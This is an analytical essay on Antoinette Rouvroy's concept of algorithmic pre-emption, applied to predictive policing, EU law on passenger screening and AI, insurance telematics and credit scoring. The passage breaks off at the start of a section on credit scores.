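# Antoinette Rouvroy's account of pre-emption, applied to predictive policing, risk scoring and automated decisions

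## What Rouvroy means by pre-emption and by acting on potentialities

Antoinette Rouvroy is a Belgian legal philosopher at the University of Namur who studies how governments and companies use large data sets to predict what people will do. Her central claim is that such prediction is a new way of governing. An insurer, a police force or an online shop with enough data can act on what somebody might do, whereas a court judges what they have already done. She and the philosopher Thomas Berns named this algorithmic governmentality, and she calls its characteristic operation pre-emption. She and others have since applied her ideas to police forecasts, credit scores and automated decisions by public bodies.

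Rouvroy, who describes herself as an "interdisciplinary" lawyer (Athanasiadou, Klumbytė and Rouvroy, 2022), first worked on genetics. Her 2007 book examined what predictive genetic tests mean for equal opportunity in the job and insurance markets. The person at risk in that debate is healthy and may stay healthy, but an insurer can already charge them as a future patient. The same problem runs through her later work. In *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l'art de ne pas changer le monde*, Rouvroy (2016) recalls that when she turned to big data, most commentators saw a threat to personal data. She thought the Central issue was instead how the new statistics change the way norms work and the way people obey them.

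Governmentality is the French philosopher Michel Foucault's term for the many ways of steering other people's conduct, of which giving orders is only one. In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy (2013) takes governing broadly, as framing the field in which others can act, so employers, insurers, search engines and schoolteachers govern too. Foucault described several regimes of power. A sovereign rules by the right to kill, a disciplinary institution trains people until they hold themselves to its norms, and biopower manages the life of populations. Rouvroy places algorithmic governmentality after these but does not suppose that it has replaced them.

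Rouvroy and Berns have given different accounts of how close algorithmic governmentality is to Foucault's own categories. In *Le nouveau pouvoir statistique* (2010), they declared it incommensurable with the arts of government he had described, including liberalism. In *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (2013), they found it rather close to what he called an apparatus of security, which regulates a milieu so that people and goods keep moving, without needing to forbid or prescribe. The later view fits their examples better. Rouvroy does not claim to be a faithful reader of Foucault. In *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016), which records a talk she gave in Paris in 2014 and her discussion afterwards with the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, she pleads the "alibi of being a lawyer and not a philosopher".

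### From traces to treatment

In their 2013 article, Rouvroy and Berns define algorithmic governmentality as a rationality based on the automated collection, aggregation and analysis of mass data to model, anticipate and affect possible behaviour in advance. They divide the process into collecting, mining and acting, but concede that these stages merge in practice. One of their examples, a flight from Brussels to Pisa, illustrates the whole sequence.

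A traveller looks up a ticket for a trip in three days and sees a price of 180 euros. They search elsewhere, find nothing cheaper and come back half an hour later. The airline's site has recorded all this. Rouvroy and Berns call such records traces. A single trace, such as one visit to one page, means almost nothing by itself. People abandon traces more than they hand them over, and firms and state agencies keep them by default, often before anyone has decided how to use them.

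Software then searches the accumulated traces for correlations. Traditional statisticians gathered data to test a hypothesis, whereas here the hypothesis comes out of the data. The software might find that people who return within the hour and want to leave within days will buy at almost any price, and nobody at the airline has to know why. Rouvroy calls this kind of knowledge data behaviourism, meaning the prediction of conduct from data alone, without considering people's motives or what they might say about themselves.

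The pattern becomes a profile, here that of the "captive traveller". Rouvroy and Berns explained in 2010 that an organisation working with profiles makes the same prediction about everyone who matches, regardless of anything else in their lives. The traveller can observe their own clicks but not the profile.

The last step is the adjustment. The traveller returns to find that the price has risen to 230 euros, takes this as a warning and buys before thinking it over, although the ticket still costs 180 euros from another computer. Whatever the traveller does next is added to the data and refines the profile, so a wrong guess never counts as a failure. Rouvroy and Berns do not name the airline, and their figures are hypothetical. Their example explains the mechanism but is not evidence of how often airlines use it.

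The claim that there is no prior hypothesis is too strong. Data miners may do without a theory of which traces matter, but they still choose what to look for. Somebody at the airline must first have decided that willingness to pay was worth predicting. Rouvroy's own report for the Council of Europe, *Of Data and Men* (2016), describes supervised learning, in which people train a program on examples that already contain the expected results. She adds that every such program carries assumptions about its environment.

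### What a legal ban leaves intact

Rouvroy compares all this with the law, where she values largely the same features that reformers complain about: it is slow, it acts after the fact, and people break it. In *The end(s) of critique* she draws on Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, who saw two laws in every law, one that directs the citizen and another that tells the judge to punish anyone who disobeys. The threat of punishment gives people a reason to obey but leaves them able to disobey.

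The ability to break a rule matters because someone who breaks it can come before a court, explain themselves and argue that the rule is unjust or does not cover their case. A judge who agrees makes the injustice public, and the legislature may then have to change the law. Rouvroy and Berns therefore speak of a "right to disobedience", while admitting that no legal text has ever stated one. If an authority makes the offence impossible, there is no offender and so no trial at which to contest the rule. They grant that this is more efficient, but argue that it sidelines the judge and upsets the balance between courts and legislature.

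Rouvroy uses "potentiality", or sometimes "virtuality", to mean what a person could do but may never do, which the law leaves alone. She takes from the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben the idea that a faculty exists even when nobody exercises it, and does not vanish when somebody does. Her argument does not depend on free will, so pointing out that human choices have causes does not answer it. In the 2014 talk, she allows that the world may be wholly deterministic and says that "we have never been autonomous". She regards the self-governing legal subject as a useful fiction.

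A better reply is that locks, fences and speed bumps have always made some misconduct impossible without a hearing. Rouvroy needs to show how her cases differ, and the best candidate is their use of prediction. An adjustment based on a profile affects only the people who match it, unlike a fence, which blocks everyone and is visible to everyone. Those people have no published rule to read or challenge.

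### One word for two operations

Rouvroy distinguished prevention from pre-emption most sharply in the Paris talk. According to the text in Rouvroy and Stiegler, prevention means acting on the causes of a phenomenon, so that one knows it will or will not happen. Pre-emption leaves the causes alone and rearranges people's physical and informational surroundings so that some things become possible and others "cannot be actualised". She had not always separated the two so strictly, and in 2010 she and Berns wrote of preventive and pre-emptive power together.

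Prevention and pre-emption are harder to separate than they seem. A town that lights a dark street to deter robbers changes the surroundings, and most people would say that it also removes a cause. The distinction is about knowledge, since someone who prevents an event has some account of why it happens, while someone who pre-empts it may have only a correlation. Even pre-emption involves some causal knowledge when choosing how to act. The airline can use a correlation to predict who is likely to buy, but its belief that a higher price will hurry them is about cause and effect.

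Rouvroy also uses "pre-emption" for more than changing the surroundings. In the Council of Europe report, she writes that pre-emptive policies consist of acting as if the feared event had already occurred and taking the necessary steps at once. Her examples are refusing to insure a potential fraudster, the "preventive elimination of a potential terrorist", and steering children towards occupations based on early profiling, though she allows that such measures suit some fields better than others. The two operations can coincide, since killing a suspect also prevents that person from attacking, but usually they do not. Refusing to insure an applicant protects the insurer but leaves the applicant free to commit fraud elsewhere. Rouvroy (2020), in *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics*, describes both operations within a few lines of each other without distinguishing them.

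People may or may not know that a pre-emptive decision has affected them. Suppose a website uses a woman's profile to choose which job advertisements she sees, and leaves out the best-paid ones. Nobody has refused her anything, but she does not apply because she has no reason to suspect that the jobs exist. Rouvroy cites a similar finding from a 2015 experiment by Datta, Tschantz and Datta, in which Google showed advertisements for highly paid work much more often to users who had declared themselves male. Now suppose an insurer finds that people who stay up watching films die younger, and cancels the life cover of a man who does so. He knows at once that he has lost his cover, although he is not ill and may never be.

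So changing the surroundings can leave a person unaware, while treating the event as done imposes a loss on somebody who has done nothing. The remedies also differ. Rouvroy's claim that people can no longer contest the norm fits the missing advertisement very well. It fits the cancelled policy less well, because the cancellation is a decision with a date and an author, and a court could in principle review it. But the policyholder has no obvious defence, since the fact that he has not died does not rebut a forecast.

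Potentiality connects the two. It includes both the ability to do what others forbid and the ability to refrain from what others expect. An authority that closes off an option removes the first. An insurer who charges for a death that has not occurred ignores the second, along with the chance that the person will be spared by luck. In the talk, Rouvroy asks for the second to be protected too, when she defends the possibility of "not being judged in advance" by one's online profile.

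### The bypassed subject

Rouvroy often says that algorithmic governmentality has no subject. She means that those governing in this way no longer need to address people's understanding or will. She and Berns explicitly reject the reading that people lose these faculties. Those governing work with fragments below the level of the person, such as a click, a location or a purchase, and with profiles above it, built from the fragments of thousands of people. No one asks the individual what they intended. Rouvroy considers this a serious loss because she holds, with the American philosopher Judith Butler, that people become subjects partly by giving an account of themselves, whether or not the account is true.

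Rights over personal data therefore leave much of the problem unsolved, since a firm can build a profile from anonymous records and apply it to someone who supplied none of them. Rouvroy remarks that even a person who never goes online has neighbours who do. She also disagrees with many scholars of surveillance, who expect watched people to grow cautious and conform. She thinks this kind of government may reduce that effect, because people cannot adapt to a norm they cannot see.

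In her Council of Europe report, Rouvroy grants that insurance premiums which follow a customer's daily driving or diet could have desirable incentive effects. This fits badly with her claim that the system avoids the reflective subject, because an incentive works only on somebody who notices it, understands it and decides to respond. Her claim therefore holds for some uses of profiles but not all, and it describes hidden adjustments far better than a price the customer knows how to lower.

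### Whether the predictions have to be right

In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy sets aside whether the algorithms' predictions are valid. That question is "not really crucial" for her because she wants to find out what people stop doing once they rely on systems that seem to work: interpreting, weighing, and arguing over criteria. She and Berns took the same position in 2010. They wrote that anyone can show the predictions are partial or self-fulfilling, but that this will not change the appearance that reality itself requires this kind of government.

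A vendor does not answer Rouvroy's objection by reporting high accuracy, nor does an engineer by removing a bias from the training data. Unlike many objections to prediction, hers gets stronger as the predictions improve, because a near-perfect forecast would give officials a better excuse for acting early and leave everyone else less room to surprise them.

Rouvroy's argument still depends on the systems having real effects, and the two operations differ again here. Cancelling a policy harms the policyholder even if the forecast was worthless, but changing someone's surroundings takes away their ability to act otherwise only if the change works. If travellers ignore the higher fare and wait, they have kept their freedom, and Rouvroy has described only what the airline hoped to achieve. She and Berns assert in the 2010 article that pre-emptive action "of course" produces real effects of power,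 but they offer no measurements. At that time they also wrote of eradicating the virtual. By 2016 Rouvroy was careful to say that neutralising uncertainty does not abolish it, which is more plausible but leaves open how much room people still have to act otherwise.

In the Paris discussion, Stiegler accepted her description but thought that what she described was irrational and could lead only to failure. His example was Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, who admitted after the crash of 2008 that he had been wrong to trust automated models built on some twenty years of data. Rouvroy agreed that it was irrational. But if bad predictions can bring a system down, their validity affects how long anyone can govern by them.

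Rouvroy does explain why evidence is hard to get: officials who act on a prediction change the situation, so they can no longer see what would have happened otherwise. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. This difficulty is serious, but an organisation can get around it by ignoring the recommendation in a random share of cases and comparing the results. False positives are a more awkward problem for her. Rouvroy and Berns observe that people who screen for fraud or terrorism do not count a false positive as a failure, because they aim to miss no true case. But false positives are people who were never going to commit the act, the people she most wants to protect, and nobody can tell how many there are without asking whether the predictions are right.

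## Predictive policing and pre-emptive security

Police forces use two main kinds of forecasting software. One predicts where and when a crime is likely, and the other predicts who is likely to be involved. In Rouvroy's terms, sending a patrol to a place where the software predicts crime changes people's surroundings, while visiting a person it has flagged comes closer to treating the predicted crime as if it had already happened.

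### From crime records to a patrol or a visit

PredPol, the best-known program for forecasting where crime will happen, came out of research at the University of California, Los Angeles. Andrejevic (2017), in *To Preempt a Thief*, reports that its designers adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. The model gives each part of the city a background rate of crime. Every recorded crime raises the expected rate nearby, as one tremor makes another more likely, and the effect fades with time. The program adds these increases to the background rate and marks the places with the highest totals as red boxes on a map, and commanders send patrols there. According to Andrejevic, Dencik and Treré (2020), in *From pre-emption to slowness*, the forecast extends 10 to 12 hours ahead, which leaves enough time to dispatch a car.

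A rival program, HunchLab, uses much more data, including the locations of bars and churches, the schedule of home games and the phase of the moon. Its users learned that aggravated assaults in Chicago were less common on windy days. Police can move a patrol in response without knowing why, so HunchLab is a good example of what Rouvroy calls data behaviourism. PredPol is a weaker example because its designers began with a hypothesis about how crime spreads.

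The best-documented list of people is Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the city's police introduced in 2013 and dropped in 2019. *Algorithmic paranoia* (Sheehey, 2018) describes how it worked. The software scored people from 0 to 500 by their estimated risk of being involved in a violent crime, as attacker or victim, and a score of 250 or more brought extra police attention. After a long legal dispute with the Chicago Sun-Times, the police released a version of the data in 2017. It covered some 400,000 people and showed eight inputs. Two counted how often someone had been shot or assaulted, and three counted arrests for violence, drugs and weapons. The others were age at the latest arrest, gang affiliation and the recent trend in their criminal activity. The police later removed gang affiliation and drug arrests because they had little effect on the score.

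Officers could look up the scores. Police also worked with social workers and community leaders to hand-deliver letters to some people on the list. Each letter set out the person's earlier arrests and the sentence they might face for a future offence. The programme also offered access to social services. If police later arrested a recipient for any crime, the district commander would seek the highest possible charges. Chicago's police delivered about 1,400 of these letters between 2013 and 2016.

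### The potential terrorist

Rouvroy's Council of Europe report focuses mainly on the "potential terrorist" and says little about street crime. She argues that detection systems in this field look for what comes before a declared intention or the first steps towards carrying it out, often before the person is conscious of it. Criminal law normally applies only after an offence, or at least an attempt or some act of preparation.

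Her description amounts to a shift from penal logic to intelligence logic. A prosecutor has to show a court what somebody did, whereas an intelligence analyst only has to persuade a superior that somebody is worth watching or stopping. That person may never hear the reasons.

Rouvroy's clearest examples are airports and customs posts. She reports the argument that automatic profiling should replace security staff and customs officers because software is blind to the social categories that prejudice people. She cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who suspects that most people dislike data mining because it would expose everyone to scrutiny, and they would rather the burden fell on small groups without political power. Rouvroy does not accept that the software is neutral, because its data come from an unequal society. She also imagines an airport system that responds to suspicious behaviour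 by stopping the lifts and escalators and closing the doors. If guards thought the alarm was mistaken and ignored it, the whole airport would stay shut.

In *Le régime de vérité numérique* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2015), the French text of the Paris talk, Rouvroy makes the stronger claim that those who govern through big data are no longer content to calculate probabilities, and try to deal in advance with whatever those calculations miss. This does not describe PredPol or the Chicago list, which rank places and people by probability, as actuaries have long done. It fits counter-terrorism better, because officials may act on an attack that they consider merely possible. But terrorist attacks are so rare that data mining has few past cases from which to learn a pattern.

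### Pre-emption in security studies

Scholars of security developed their own concept of pre-emption, largely in response to the American "war on terror". The philosopher Brian Massumi argued in 2007 that prevention assumes a threat with knowable causes, whereas pre-emption acts on a threat that has not yet taken shape. It may even help produce the threat by provoking an enemy into the open. Rouvroy's concept differs in that pre-emption usually closes off an event. The geographer Louise Amoore examined border and risk-scoring software in *The Politics of Possibility* (2013). On Sheehey's reading of Amoore, such software turns an uncertain future into something officials can act on now.

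Sheehey builds on Amoore and Foucault, without citing Rouvroy, to examine how predictive policing treats time. Police traditionally react to a crime that has happened, while a predictive force acts on one that "will have happened", treating a possibility as settled in order to stop it. Sheehey calls this style paranoid, because no warning can come too early. She adds that the software also fixes the past in place, since arrest records partly reflect where the police chose to look, and the forecast then sends them back to the same people. On Chicago's list, about 90% of the 154 people with the maximum score were black. She concludes that the list closed off the future for some residents but not others. She offers this as a correction to Amoore, who describes pre-emption as though it applied to everyone equally. Rouvroy's more abstract passages need the same correction.

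Andrejevic, who does not cite Rouvroy either, draws almost the same line between prevention and pre-emption as she does. Preventing crime means working on the conditions that lead to it, for instance by running midnight basketball games for young people. Deterring it means letting people know that someone is watching. Those who pre-empt crime assume that some people will respond to neither, so they monitor everyone and try to arrive just before the act. Andrejevic fears that debate about whether the police have enough data will replace public debate about the causes of crime. As evidence, he notes that in 2004 the US government replaced a federal grant that had supported community crime prevention with one for equipment and training. That was years before PredPol, so predictive software cannot have caused the change, though the same priorities may have led to both.

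These writers give Rouvroy's account some support, but less than if they had started somewhere else, since Sheehey and Andrejevic also work from Foucault.

### A list of a thousand names

Suppose a city has 100,000 residents, of whom 100 will commit a violent offence next year if the police do nothing new. The police obtain a list of 1,000 names, and 50 of the 100 are on it. This is an impressive forecast, because a person on the list has a 5% chance of offending, against 0.1% for the average resident. Yet 950 of the 1,000 would not have offended, and any visits or extra stops would affect them too. The list also misses the other 50 offenders.

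An engineer would try to reduce the 950. Suppose a later list has only 100 names and is right about 95 of them. Many critics would have much less to complain about, but Rouvroy would still object on behalf of the 95, who have done nothing yet and could still choose not to act.

This position is difficult to hold without qualification. If the police had such good grounds to think that a man was about to shoot someone, few people would want them to wait. Whether they should intervene also depends heavily on what they would do to him, since detention burdens him far more than an offer of help. Rouvroy does not say which fields she thinks pre-emption suits.

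If the list correctly identifies someone and a visit persuades him not to offend, nobody can tell him apart from the 950. Rouvroy's point about lost evidence applies here, since a year with few offences among those on the list might mean that the visits worked or that the forecast was wrong.

Andrejevic, Dencik and Treré similarly argue that nobody can show both that a prediction was accurate and that the police prevented the crime. They allow an exception when officers catch someone in the act, and PredPol's promoters had a favourite story of this kind from Santa Cruz, California. In the version Andrejevic quotes, an officer eating lunch in a car park on the day's list saw two women trying to break into cars. Andrejevic, Dencik and Treré write that the women were peering into cars, and that police arrested them on outstanding warrants and for possessing drugs. If the second version is right,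 even this example does not show that a theft was about to happen.

### What trials can recover

A controlled trial avoids this problem for groups. The police could divide the 1,000 names at random and visit 500 of the people but not the other 500. Each half should include about 25 people who would offend if left alone. If 25 of the unvisited people offend but only 15 of the visited ones do, the best estimate is that the visits stopped ten people from offending. The unvisited half also shows how often the forecast was wrong.

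But 485 of the visited people did not offend, and nobody can tell which ten of them would have done so without a visit. Rouvroy's argument therefore still holds for the individual, who can never prove that he was one of the other 475. Trials of rare events also need many participants. With groups of this size, a gap of ten or more would appear about one time in ten even if the visits had no effect.

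In 2012 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran a trial of place-based crime forecasting in Shreveport, Louisiana. Its researchers Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood randomly assigned some police districts to use forecasts of property crime, while others continued to use conventional maps of recent crime. In their 2014 report, they found no statistically significant difference in property crime between the two groups. The trial included few districts, and commanders did not follow the plan consistently, so it could have missed a modest effect.

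PredPol's developers reported a better result from Los Angeles, whose police used the program until 2020. According to the university news item that Andrejevic quotes, patrols in boxes chosen by the computer reduced crime by 4.3 offences a week, or 7.4%, compared with two a week when people chose the boxes. Mohler and colleagues, who published the trial in 2015, randomly assigned each day either the computer's map or an analyst's, so the comparison between the maps is a real experiment. The 7.4% figure is weaker evidence because it compares recorded crime with an estimate of crime without those patrols. The researchers also had a stake in the product.

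In a non-randomised study, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood compared people on the first version of Chicago's list, which had about 400 names, with similar people who were not on it. Sheehey reports their 2016 finding that people on the list were neither more nor less likely to become victims of a shooting, and that the list had no effect on the city's homicide trend. People on the list may, however, have been more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Closer police attention could explain that as easily as more shooting could. If it does, the list changed what the police did without preventing any violence that the researchers could detect. This supports Rouvroy's view that acting on a prediction changes the situation, but the list fell far short of making shootings impossible.

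### How officers use the software

Researchers who have watched the police at work also find that these systems deliver less than the vendors promised. In the thesis *The Digital Leviathan*, Karlsson (2024) studied POL-INTEL, a platform that the American company Palantir built for the Danish police to combine and analyse their databases. The police called it a "super weapon". Karlsson, who draws mainly on critical theory and on science and technology studies, interviewed officers and found that the promised effects and working methods rarely materialised in full. Karlsson also traces police prediction back to the 17th century, which counts against treating it as a product of big data.

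Simon Egbert and Susanne Krasmann reached a similar conclusion about Germany in their 2020 article *Predictive policing: not yet, but soon preemptive?* German police forces mostly forecast burglaries, on the theory that burglars soon return to an area where they have succeeded. Egbert and Krasmann, who take their idea of pre-emption from security studies, saw this as fairly conventional prevention but expected it to become more pre-emptive as the police combined more kinds of data.

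British officers told Andrejevic, Dencik and Treré that their own judgement came first. Avon and Somerset police began using software called Qlik Sense in 2016 and came to apply it to more than 30 tasks, including risk assessments of offenders. Officers who acted against the model had to record and explain their decision, and managers traced gaps in the data to individual officers. A force can therefore insist that officers make the decisions and still make it harder for them to disagree with the model.

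Andrejevic, Dencik and Treré, who do not cite Rouvroy, defend slowness against pre-emption, meaning the time people need to deliberate and change their minds. They worry that officers who learn the job with the software will lack the experience to challenge it. The officers they interviewed still valued that time, but the interviews do not show how often anyone used it to overrule the model.

### Officers at the door

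Andrejevic describes the case of Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old in Chicago whom an officer visited one summer to warn him that the police were watching. Such a visit confronts the person, which conflicts with Rouvroy's claim that algorithmic governmentality avoids confronting people. Andrejevic acknowledges that such warnings are an old disciplinary method, because they work only on someone who can understand them and change course. The visits also count against Sheehey's claim that the police treated the crime as inevitable, since warning someone who has no choice is pointless.

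The threat in the letter is closer to Rouvroy's theory than the visit is. Two people could commit the same offence and face different charges because the police had earlier identified one as a risk. The prediction would count against that person even when there was an actual offence to judge.

Pasco County, Florida, is a harsher case. The sheriff's office used arrest histories and other intelligence to list people it considered likely to offend, then sent deputies to their homes repeatedly, often without a warrant or evidence of a new crime. A 2020 Tampa Bay Times investigation found that the programme had affected almost 1,000 people in five years. Deputies issued fines for overgrown grass and missing mailbox numbers. A former deputy told the newspaper the aim was to make people's lives miserable "until they move or sue".

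Some residents sued, and in 2024 the sheriff's office settled and admitted that it had violated their constitutional rights. Rouvroy is therefore wrong if she means that people can never contest this kind of power. But these residents knew they were targets, and the searches and fines gave them something definite to challenge in court. If the deputies had only watched them more closely, they might never have learned of the list. Rouvroy's claim that people cannot contest the norm holds better for the ranking than for what officers do with it.

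### What European law leaves permitted

Airlines flying into or out of the European Union must give their booking records to national police units, which check them against watchlists and criteria for suspicious travel. Matthias Leese argued in 2014, while the EU was still debating the scheme, that safeguards written for familiar categories such as religion would not cover patterns found in data. Leese, like Rouvroy, starts from Foucault's work on government.

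The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the scheme, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled on it in June 2022. The directive allows only "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held that this excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. The judges reasoned that it might be impossible to find out why such a system had picked out a passenger, who would then have no effective remedy. This reasoning is very close to Rouvroy's concern. The Court also noted that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected at least five out of six automated matches.

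The Court nevertheless let the scheme continue in a narrower form. Police units may still screen passengers against fixed criteria set by people, but only to detect terrorism or serious crime connected with air travel, and an officer must review each match. The ruling does not obviously stop analysts from finding a pattern with machine learning and then writing it down as a fixed rule.

The EU's AI Act targets individual prediction more directly. Since February 2025 it has prohibited the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of their personality. In the preamble, the legislators explain that people should always be judged on their "actual behaviour", a principle that closely matches Rouvroy's own view.

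The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Police may use AI to support a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The ban generally does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, so it does not protect the "potential terrorist" on an intelligence service's list. Whether the ban would cover a score like Chicago's is open to dispute. Its defenders could point out that arrests are verifiable facts, and its opponents could reply that those facts concern earlier crimes, not the one the police expect.

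## Insurance and credit scoring

Insurers charged people for predicted events long before police forces had forecasting software. A life insurer in 1900 could not predict which customers would die that year, but it did not need to, because it knew roughly how many would. Rouvroy thinks large data sets are ending this arrangement.

### Why a risk needs a population

Rouvroy takes her account of insurance from François Ewald, a French historian of the welfare state who had been Foucault's assistant. Ewald distinguishes an accident, which happens to one person and not another, from the risk of an accident, which an insurer can calculate only across a population. In a passage that Rouvroy quotes in her Council of Europe report, he writes, "Strictly speaking there is no such thing as an individual risk." A company that insured a single house would be betting on whether the house burned down. If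 the company insured 10,000 similar houses and expected 20 fires a year, it could collect the cost of those fires in advance from all the owners, most of whom would never claim.

The owners agree to this because none of them knows whose house will burn. Cevolini and Esposito, in *From pool to profile* (2020), therefore describe shared uncertainty as a resource for insurers as well as a problem. They are sociologists and do not use Rouvroy's concepts, but they share her concern with what happens to the pool when the insurer can tell its members apart.

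### The post-actuarial thesis

Rouvroy calls a society post-actuarial when insurers charge each person for their own predicted risk, perhaps changing the premium daily, and policyholders no longer share one another's losses. She argues that perfectly individualised premiums would leave insurance without a purpose. In an interview with the Green European Journal, she says that the insurance world "dies" and that the idea of risk "completely disappears".

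In the Paris talk, Rouvroy suggests that life insurers could search social media and mailing lists for customers who are victims of domestic violence. This would be easy because many victims look for advice and company in online forums. According to the text in Rouvroy and Stiegler, an insurer could defend this as perfectly rational, since people at lower risk would no longer pay for people at higher risk. Rouvroy replies that society ought to share the burden of such a misfortune. She moves quickly from a higher premium to no cover at all, with the insurer regarding the victim as "almost already dead".

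She presents the case as imaginary, but something similar had already happened. In 1994 the staff of a US congressional subcommittee found that eight of the country's 16 largest insurers considered domestic violence when deciding whom to cover and what to charge. Many American states later banned the practice, so the law could protect victims once people knew what insurers were doing. Insurers' searches of social media would be harder to detect, and would also harm victims who learned of them and stopped asking for help.

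Rouvroy told the Green European Journal that adjusting car insurance premiums to the way somebody drives can have positive aspects, but that adjusting premiums to supermarket purchases is "highly problematic". She says little about why the two differ. One possible reason is that bad driving causes crashes and endangers other people, whereas grocery purchases are weak evidence about the buyer's health and reveal a lot about their private life. In the Council of Europe report, Rouvroy compares such records to the genetic tests she had studied earlier. Cevolini and Esposito note that many countries restrict insurers' access to genetic information, but that these restrictions mostly do not cover other kinds of data.

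### A thousand life policies

Suppose 1,000 people buy life insurance that pays 100,000 to the family of anyone who dies within the year. The insurer expects ten deaths, which will cost it 1,000,000, so it charges everyone 1,000, leaving aside its expenses and profit. It then adopts a model that divides the customers into two groups. In one, 900 people have a 0.5% chance of dying and now pay 500 each. In the other, 100 people have a 5.5% chance and pay 5,500 each. The insurer still expects ten deaths and collects 1,000,000, but 450,000 of that total has shifted from the larger group to the smaller one.

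Rouvroy's argument is strong in the case of the 100. On average, 94.5% of them will survive the year, having paid 4,500 more than before because of a predicted death that did not happen. Those who cannot afford the new price lose their cover, although as a group the 100 need it most.

But the insurer still treats these 100 people as a pool. At 5,500 each, the premiums of those who survive pay the families of the five or six who do not. If the insurer were certain that a customer would die, it would have to charge 100,000 for a policy that paid 100,000, and nobody would buy one. Even the 5.5% figure has to come from a larger population, because chance alone could easily produce three deaths or eight in one year's records of 100 people.

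Rouvroy is right about the extreme case. If a model could name the ten people in a pool of 1,000 who were going to die, the other 990 would need no insurance and the ten could not buy any. Finer but still imperfect prediction makes pools smaller and more unequal without abolishing them. Steiner (2018) argues that pooling risks and selecting them are "necessarily mixed", since insurers in a market have always sorted their customers and turned some away. In the passage Rouvroy quotes, Ewald likewise says that the insurer creates its population "by selecting and dividing". Rouvroy's contrast between an actuarial past and a post-actuarial future is therefore too sharp.

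Competition can push insurers to sort customers into finer groups whether or not they want to. If one company keeps charging everybody 1,000 while a rival offers the 900 a policy at 500, the 900 will leave. The first company then has 100 customers who pay 100,000 in total and are expected to cost it 550,000. A legislature or a court can prevent this by forbidding all insurers to use a given fact. The EU's Court of Justice did this for a customer's sex in 2011, although Cevolini and Esposito cite research suggesting that detailed driving data could let insurers get round the ban.

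### What insurers do with driving data

Car insurance is the best place to test the thesis because insurers have spent years experimenting with telematics, the data that a phone or a device in the car sends back about each journey. In the schemes that Cevolini and Esposito describe, the device records speed, braking, cornering and night driving. The insurer converts the records into points and regularly sends the driver a score. Drivers with good scores earn rewards, such as money back on fuel or a discount at renewal, while drivers with poor scores miss the rewards but face no other penalty.

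Unlike the older no-claims discount, which depends on whether the driver has made a claim, the telematics reward depends on whether the insurer considers the driving safe. A driver who has never had an accident can therefore still lose it. Some actuaries suggest taking near misses into account too. Cevolini and Esposito interpret this as reasoning that insurers should treat drivers who often narrowly avoid a crash as if they had already claimed. This is very close to what Rouvroy means by treating a predicted event as if it had happened.

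The score can also be unfair in ways that a driver would struggle to contest. Cevolini and Esposito imagine a mother who drives at night to collect her son from a nightclub because she does not want him on the road with drunk drivers. The insurer lowers her score even though she made the trip out of caution. A baker who has to drive to work before dawn must either accept a poor score or refuse the device and go without the discount.

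Cevolini and Esposito fear that such schemes will reverse what Ewald saw as the social function of insurance, which was to free people to take risks because they knew they were covered. Snapshot, an American scheme, advises its customers to "drive less overall". Cevolini and Esposito's worry resembles Rouvroy's concern for potentiality, but the driver knows about the score and can decide that the trip is worth the lost discount.

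In 2020, Cevolini and Esposito found that insurers used driving data to supplement the usual factors, such as the driver's age and the power of the engine, but not to replace them. They added that insurers had not yet applied predictive algorithms to pricing itself. Barry and Charpentier (2020), in *Personalization as a promise*, reviewed the research on pricing with telematics and likewise concluded that insurers had not moved from pricing classes of drivers to pricing individuals.

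François and Voldoire (2022), in *The revolution that did not happen*, found that French insurers had experimented with big data in car insurance and had all concluded that it would not be profitable, at least in the short and medium term. Moral and political objections were secondary. These studies test the general promise of a revolution in insurance, not Rouvroy's version of it, but the French result counts against her thesis as a description of the present. It is less reassuring about the future, because a company that rejected individual pricing because of its cost may return to it when the cost falls.

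More recent research mostly agrees. In *Artificial Intelligence and Personalization of Insurance*, Charpentier and Vamparys (2025) still see a significant gap between the predicted disruption and what insurers do. They identify eight obstacles, including customers' reluctance to accept connected devices, the difficulty of explaining prices and insurers' inertia. *The Old Regime (of Mutualisation) and the Revolution (of Big Data)*, published in the British Journal of Sociology, adds that European insurers were trying to individualise risk long before big data, and that their attempts to do so with big data have so far been inconclusive.

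There is some evidence on the other side. *Prescriptive Optimization for Adaptive Auto-insurance Pricing with Telematics Data* (2026) opens by stating that telematics has "significantly transformed" the car insurance industry. The statement introduces a new pricing method rather than a survey of the market, but that method includes learning each driver's sensitivity to price from the driving data. An insurer could use this estimate to encourage safer driving. It could also use it to charge more to customers who were unlikely to leave, much as the airline does in Rouvroy and Berns's example. The premium would then no longer follow the risk.

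The case of an American driver named Dahl supports Rouvroy more directly. ESSEC Metalab recounts that his premium rose sharply and other companies also quoted him high prices. An agent then hinted that his own car was the cause. Dahl used consumer data laws to obtain a 258-page file from the data broker LexisNexis. It listed 640 journeys over six months, with every hard brake and rapid acceleration. General Motors had been sharing the data without his knowledge. He could not have adapted his driving to a norm he did not know existed. But he did obtain the file, and in January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement barring General Motors from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

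Life and health insurers have done less with behavioural data. Cevolini and Esposito call policies that track customers' lifestyles a very limited and possibly unrealistic business. The South African insurer Discovery comes closest to Rouvroy's supermarket example, since its Vitality programme gives members money back on healthy food from partner shops. But members join knowingly and are rewarded for what they buy, whereas Rouvroy fears premiums based on records that customers never meant an insurer to see.

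### How a lender scores an applicant

Developers build a credit score from the records of people who have already borrowed. They mark those who fell seriously behind within a set period, often two years, and look for earlier facts that distinguish them from those who paid. Each fact adds or subtracts points. In the standard American score, produced by FICO, past payments count for about 35% and the amounts owed for 30%. The rest comes from the length of the person's credit history, recent applications and the mix of loans. The lender sets a cut-off, refuses applicants below it and usually charges more to those just above.

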